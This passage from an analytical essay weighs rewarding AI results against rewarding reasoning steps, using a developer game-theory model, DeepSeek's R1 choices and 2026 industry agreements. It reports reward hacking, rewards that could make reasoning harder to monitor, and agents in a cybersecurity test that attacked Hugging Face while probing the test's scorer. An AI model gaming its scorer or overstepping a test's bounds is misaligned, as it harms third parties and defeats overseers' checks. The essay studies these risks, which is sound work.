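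Mathematicians reached this limit before AI did. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees couldn't certify the whole proof, so Hales set out to have a computer check it, according to The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

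Lean removes much of the limit in mathematics. Developers could reward a model for formal steps that no person understands, and the model would gain nothing from steps that merely looked good. People would still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the model or its developers claim, and that has already caused trouble. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code and the written paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

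OpenAI claimed in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists to check. When the committee released the Lean code in November, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. He doesn't dispute the logic that Lean checked. According to his later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the committee mainly assessed whether the formal statements agree with the written claims. This takes far less work than judging all 1,147 pages, but it still requires experts, who can disagree about whether the model proved what OpenAI announced.

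## Why developers reward results instead of steps

A training method can make AI safer only if developers use it. If rewarding results produces a more capable product, a company that supervises steps for safety's sake may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't, and the rival's systems will then be the most widely used. This objection holds even if process supervision makes AI as safe as its advocates hope.

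### The pull of a single score

Ought itself raised the problem in 2022, calling outcome optimization an attractor, meaning a design that developers find hard to leave once they have adopted it. A company might build a search engine from parts with clear roles, one of which judges whether a page's author is an expert. It then notices that it can raise users' overall ratings by adjusting all the parts together. After that adjustment, the part that judged expertise produces whatever number helps the ratings. Ought conceded that, on any one metric, "you could almost always do better" by optimizing for outcomes.

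The worry had precedent in computer vision and language processing, where systems trained as a whole had replaced more structured ones and done much better. Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes, and a research taste that favored it even where it worked worse.

Ought hoped that process-based systems could resist the pull toward outcomes. For example, one part of a system might propose changing some weights because the change improves results, and another part might reject the proposal because the changed component would no longer have a role that makes sense by itself. Ought admitted that this defense looked much weaker than the pull toward outcomes, since it protects only individual systems and needs a fairly clear line between components that have such a role and those that don't.

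Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post, asked why the people who maintain a system would build in such a reviewer when they would face strong pressure to optimize the whole system for the outcome. The objection seems right, because the reviewer belongs to the company, which can remove it.

Vendrov thought modular systems had a better chance of winning on cost. A company that makes robotic arms could train one network to turn camera images directly into motor commands, or it could combine a general vision network with a general movement network and share the cost of training them with many other companies. Maintainers also have a selfish reason to care about process, because a system trained only on outcomes may fail in conditions its training didn't cover. Since 2022, though, companies have mostly shared costs by building on the same large language models, which have no human-readable parts.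 Vendrov was already unsure then whether a fine-tuned model should count as process-based or outcome-based for safety purposes.

### A game between two developers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers A and B each earn 10 if they train in the same way. If only one rewards results, its system is more capable and takes 4 from the other's earnings. A developer that rewards results also creates an expected accident cost of 6, split equally between the two developers because an accident reduces trust in the whole industry. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

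| | B supervises process | B rewards results |
|---|---|---|
| A supervises process | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| A rewards results | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

A earns 1 more by rewarding results than by rewarding steps, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both reward results and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 10 each by both rewarding steps. This is called a prisoner's dilemma.

Let $s$ be what a developer gains from its rival by having the more capable system, $c$ the expected accident cost of rewarding results, and $\lambda$ the share of that cost that the developer bears itself. It rewards results whenever

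$$s > \lambda c.$$

Here 4 is greater than ½ × 6. The next table shows how several changes alter A's choice.

| Change | A's payoff if B supervises process (process / results) | A's payoff if B rewards results (process / results) | What both choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 11 | 3 / 4 | Results |
| A voluntary pledge with no penalty | 10 / 11 | 3 / 4 | Results |
| Better process supervision reduces $s$ to 2 | 10 / 9 | 5 / 4 | Process |
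| Liability makes each developer bear 5 of the 6 it causes | 10 / 9 | 5 / 4 | Process |
| A shared rule with an expected penalty of 2 | 10 / 9 | 3 / 2 | Process |

The effect of the penalty in the last row depends on how often inspectors catch violations. If they catch only one in ten, the fine must exceed 10, which is everything a developer earns when both train in the same way, to change anyone's choice. Liability is also limited because a court can't take more than a company owns, so it should deter ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. It also works poorly if nobody can establish why a system acted as it did. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

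A pledge can work without a penalty if the developers play the game repeatedly. Suppose each promises to supervise process for as long as the other does. A developer that breaks the promise gains 1 immediately but loses 6 in every later generation of models. On average, it loses more than it gains if the chance of another generation is always greater than one in seven. But each developer must be able to see how the other trains, and no single generation can be so decisive that the winner stops caring about the next.

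The game leaves out harm to the public. Including it would further widen the gap between what developers choose and what is best for everyone. The game also assumes that both developers agree on the accident cost. A developer that estimates the cost at 3 instead of 6 will reward results even if it has to pay for every accident it causes.

It is also possible that $s$ is not positive. In the ScalePRM experiments, for example, training on rewards from a process reward model gave better results in mathematics than training on verifiable rewards. If that were true of the largest models on most tasks, there would be no dilemma. Developers' choices suggest that it isn't true, or at least that they don't believe it.

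### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping step rewards

The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models (PRMs).

First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. A line of arithmetic is an obvious unit, but a model may also write a page in which it tries an approach, expresses doubt about it and goes back.

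DeepSeek also found it hard to determine whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people don't scale. R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek's model, wrote 512 solutions at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total. At PRM800K's rate of about 11 human labels per solution, labeling them all would have taken about 57 million labels, roughly 70 times as many as PRM800K contains. The number would probably have been even higher, because R1-Zero's solutions were often far longer.

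DeepSeek's remaining reason is reward hacking, which it considered inevitable with a model-based PRM. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at picking the best of several answers and at guiding a search, but concluded that their benefits didn't justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek gives no measurements to support these reasons, and cautions that its failures don't prove the approach can't work. The worry about hacking also applies to learned reward models that score only final results, so for reasoning tasks DeepSeek rejected those too and used programs that check answers and run tests. It was therefore choosing exact rewards over learned ones as much as results over steps. In mathematics and programming, exact rewards are available mainly for results.

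DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for results instead of steps, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Byrnes likewise warns that step approval caps a system's ability.

The finished R1 was less purely outcome-trained than its reputation suggests.

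| Reward used for R1 | What it scored |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The final answer, or the program's test results |
| Format | Whether the reasoning appeared between the required markers |
| Language consistency | The share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language |
| Helpfulness | The final summary only |
| Safety | The whole response, including the reasoning |

DeepSeek left R1's reasoning out of the helpfulness score to interfere with it as little as possible. The safety score did cover the reasoning, so it rewarded R1 for keeping unsafe-looking thoughts out of its text. DeepSeek had declined to grade whether the reasoning was correct, but grading whether it looked safe could make a model harder to monitor.

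DeepSeek also had trouble with its learned helpfulness reward, whose scores rose while performance on programming problems fell. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

### Where step rewards have returned

Recent guides to training language models largely agree with DeepSeek's assessment. *What Broke & Why* (2026) rates a program that checks final answers as the safest source of reward but also the sparsest, since a solution thousands of words long receives a single number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls outcome rewards simple and scalable wherever such a checker exists. It says process rewards help with long chains of reasoning, but lists expensive labels and step-level reward hacking as weaknesses.

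It is harder to say how far the most capable models depend on verifiable rewards, because leading American developers disclose little about their mix. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 on its models' pretraining offer indirect evidence, showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi infers from them that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. That suggests reward-based training matters a lot, but not which rewards produced the gains. OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning shows that language models supplied at least some of the scores, so developers of the most capable models often reward results that a model has judged.

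Step-level scrutiny has returned mainly where checking a final answer isn't enough. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and DeepSeek itself later trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs using a learned verifier that checks the argument for flaws. Agents that search for information may take many actions before they answer, and PRO-Step scores those actions separately. Other designs, such as *VeriGate*, make step-level supervision subject to an exact verifier.

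A newer method produces feedback on every token without a trained grader. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own solution, and developers calculate how likely a stronger teacher model would have been to write each token. The reward for token $y_t$, given the question $x$ and the text so far, is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

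If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is log 0.1, or about −2.3. If both give it the same chance, the reward is 0. Averaged over what the student writes, this reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

*What Broke & Why* classes this as a process reward and says there is "no scorer to fool", because the student only has to resemble the teacher. That may be slightly too strong, since a teacher will usually predict more repetition once a text starts repeating itself, so a student could in principle score well by repeating itself. More importantly, the student inherits the teacher's flaws. If the teacher learned to game its tests, the student will too. A developer training the most capable model in the world also has no stronger teacher to copy, so this method can spread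 good reasoning more easily than it can produce it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that combined rewards for steps and results are complicated to balance and may send conflicting signals.

### How much cost developers will accept

Developers sometimes keep a measure that reduces performance, which suggests that competition doesn't make safety measures impossible. DeepSeek's models increasingly mixed languages in their reasoning unless they were rewarded for using one language. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter model, this reward stopped the mixing but made programming slightly worse, and DeepSeek still used it for R1. But readable reasoning also appeals to users, so this is weak evidence that a company would accept the same loss for safety alone.

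Leaving reasoning ungraded is better evidence, because Baker and colleagues expected it to reduce performance and customers see little direct benefit from it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and OpenAI now recommends leaving reasoning ungraded. Neither safety nor competition, then, currently favors labeling the steps of private reasoning. The competition objection is stronger against advance approval and Ought's subtask systems, which require developers to give up training on the results of long tasks.

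Developers may also have to give up more to keep models monitorable. A smaller model that reasons at length can be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger one, but as Inc. Russia points out, it needs more computing power, which adds expense and delay for a company that handles millions of requests. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve what models can do without written reasoning, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Developers have so far been willing to accept modest drawbacks to keep reasoning readable, but nobody yet knows whether they would turn down a much better model to do so.

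Rewarding results also has drawbacks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. One would expect systems trained with rewards for high scores to take an interest in the scorer, but METR's finding doesn't establish which rewards led to the agents' behavior. An incident like this gives developers reason to raise their estimate of $c$ in the game. It also shows why $\lambda$ is below 1, since part of the harm fell on a company that had no say in the training.

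Ought predicted that trouble with early advanced systems would make the case for process supervision clear, and that people would then probably switch to it for the most important uses if they knew how. That hasn't happened so far. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend penalizing models for exploiting their tests, which repairs outcome supervision instead of replacing it.

Anthropic has shown that even a company known for caution adjusts its commitments to what its rivals do. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the logic of the game's right-hand column, in which a developer that holds back alone gets the worst payoff. Pausing demands a far greater sacrifice than changing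 a reward, so the reversal doesn't show that Anthropic would abandon a less demanding safety method.

Executives may prefer restraint but not want to practice it alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki published that view on September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own.

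### Agreements that touch on training

Several agreements and proposals from the autumn of 2026 could change developers' incentives, but none specifies whether to reward steps or results.

On September 29, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment (Mondaq, *Trump's AI Accord*). An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are to check the controls. The Accord contains no detailed technical standards for the auditors and no penalties. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that this was "no substitute for hard law" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders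 cheer Trump's calls*, 2026). But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could use those meetings to negotiate a shared rule on rewards.

A text announced in Paris on November 9 is similarly loose. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, agreed to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

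OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is the most relevant to rewards because it covers the incentives that training creates. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo will see selected training data and records of interventions during training, and will publish a separate report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't suppress a finding just because it is unfavorable. Rivals need this kind of visibility to keep cooperating. However, the pilot is short, and thezvi considers the arrangement weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

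Pachocki made the most ambitious proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), which is that developers compare models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI made another small sacrifice for coordination by publishing its own figures, which help its competitors. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, Altman backed Pachocki's call for common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI.

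Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, criticizes the measure for depending on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a word a 1 in 16 chance. If one treats the word as a single token, its average log-perplexity per token is log 16, or 2.77. If the other splits it into two tokens with a 1 in 4 chance each, its average is 1.39, although it predicts the word no better. OpenAI researchers replied that this is easy to correct and that they hadn't made a specific proposal.

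The proposed metric covers only pretraining, which is a more serious gap for process supervision. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, asked whether OpenAI meant to allow all later training. Two companies that started from models with the same perplexity would be equally far from the limit, even if one rewarded only approved steps and the other rewarded sales figures.

Pachocki also suggested basing the limits on other measurements, and his example of a milestone developers would have to reach before crossing one is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. If developers adopted and enforced such a limit, a company that couldn't monitor its models would have to stop, and so would its rivals. The whole industry would then need better oversight to continue, so a training method that preserved oversight could become worth using despite the loss in performance. To apply such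 a rule to rewards, inspectors would need access to the code that calculates them, since they couldn't tell from a finished model how its developers scored it.
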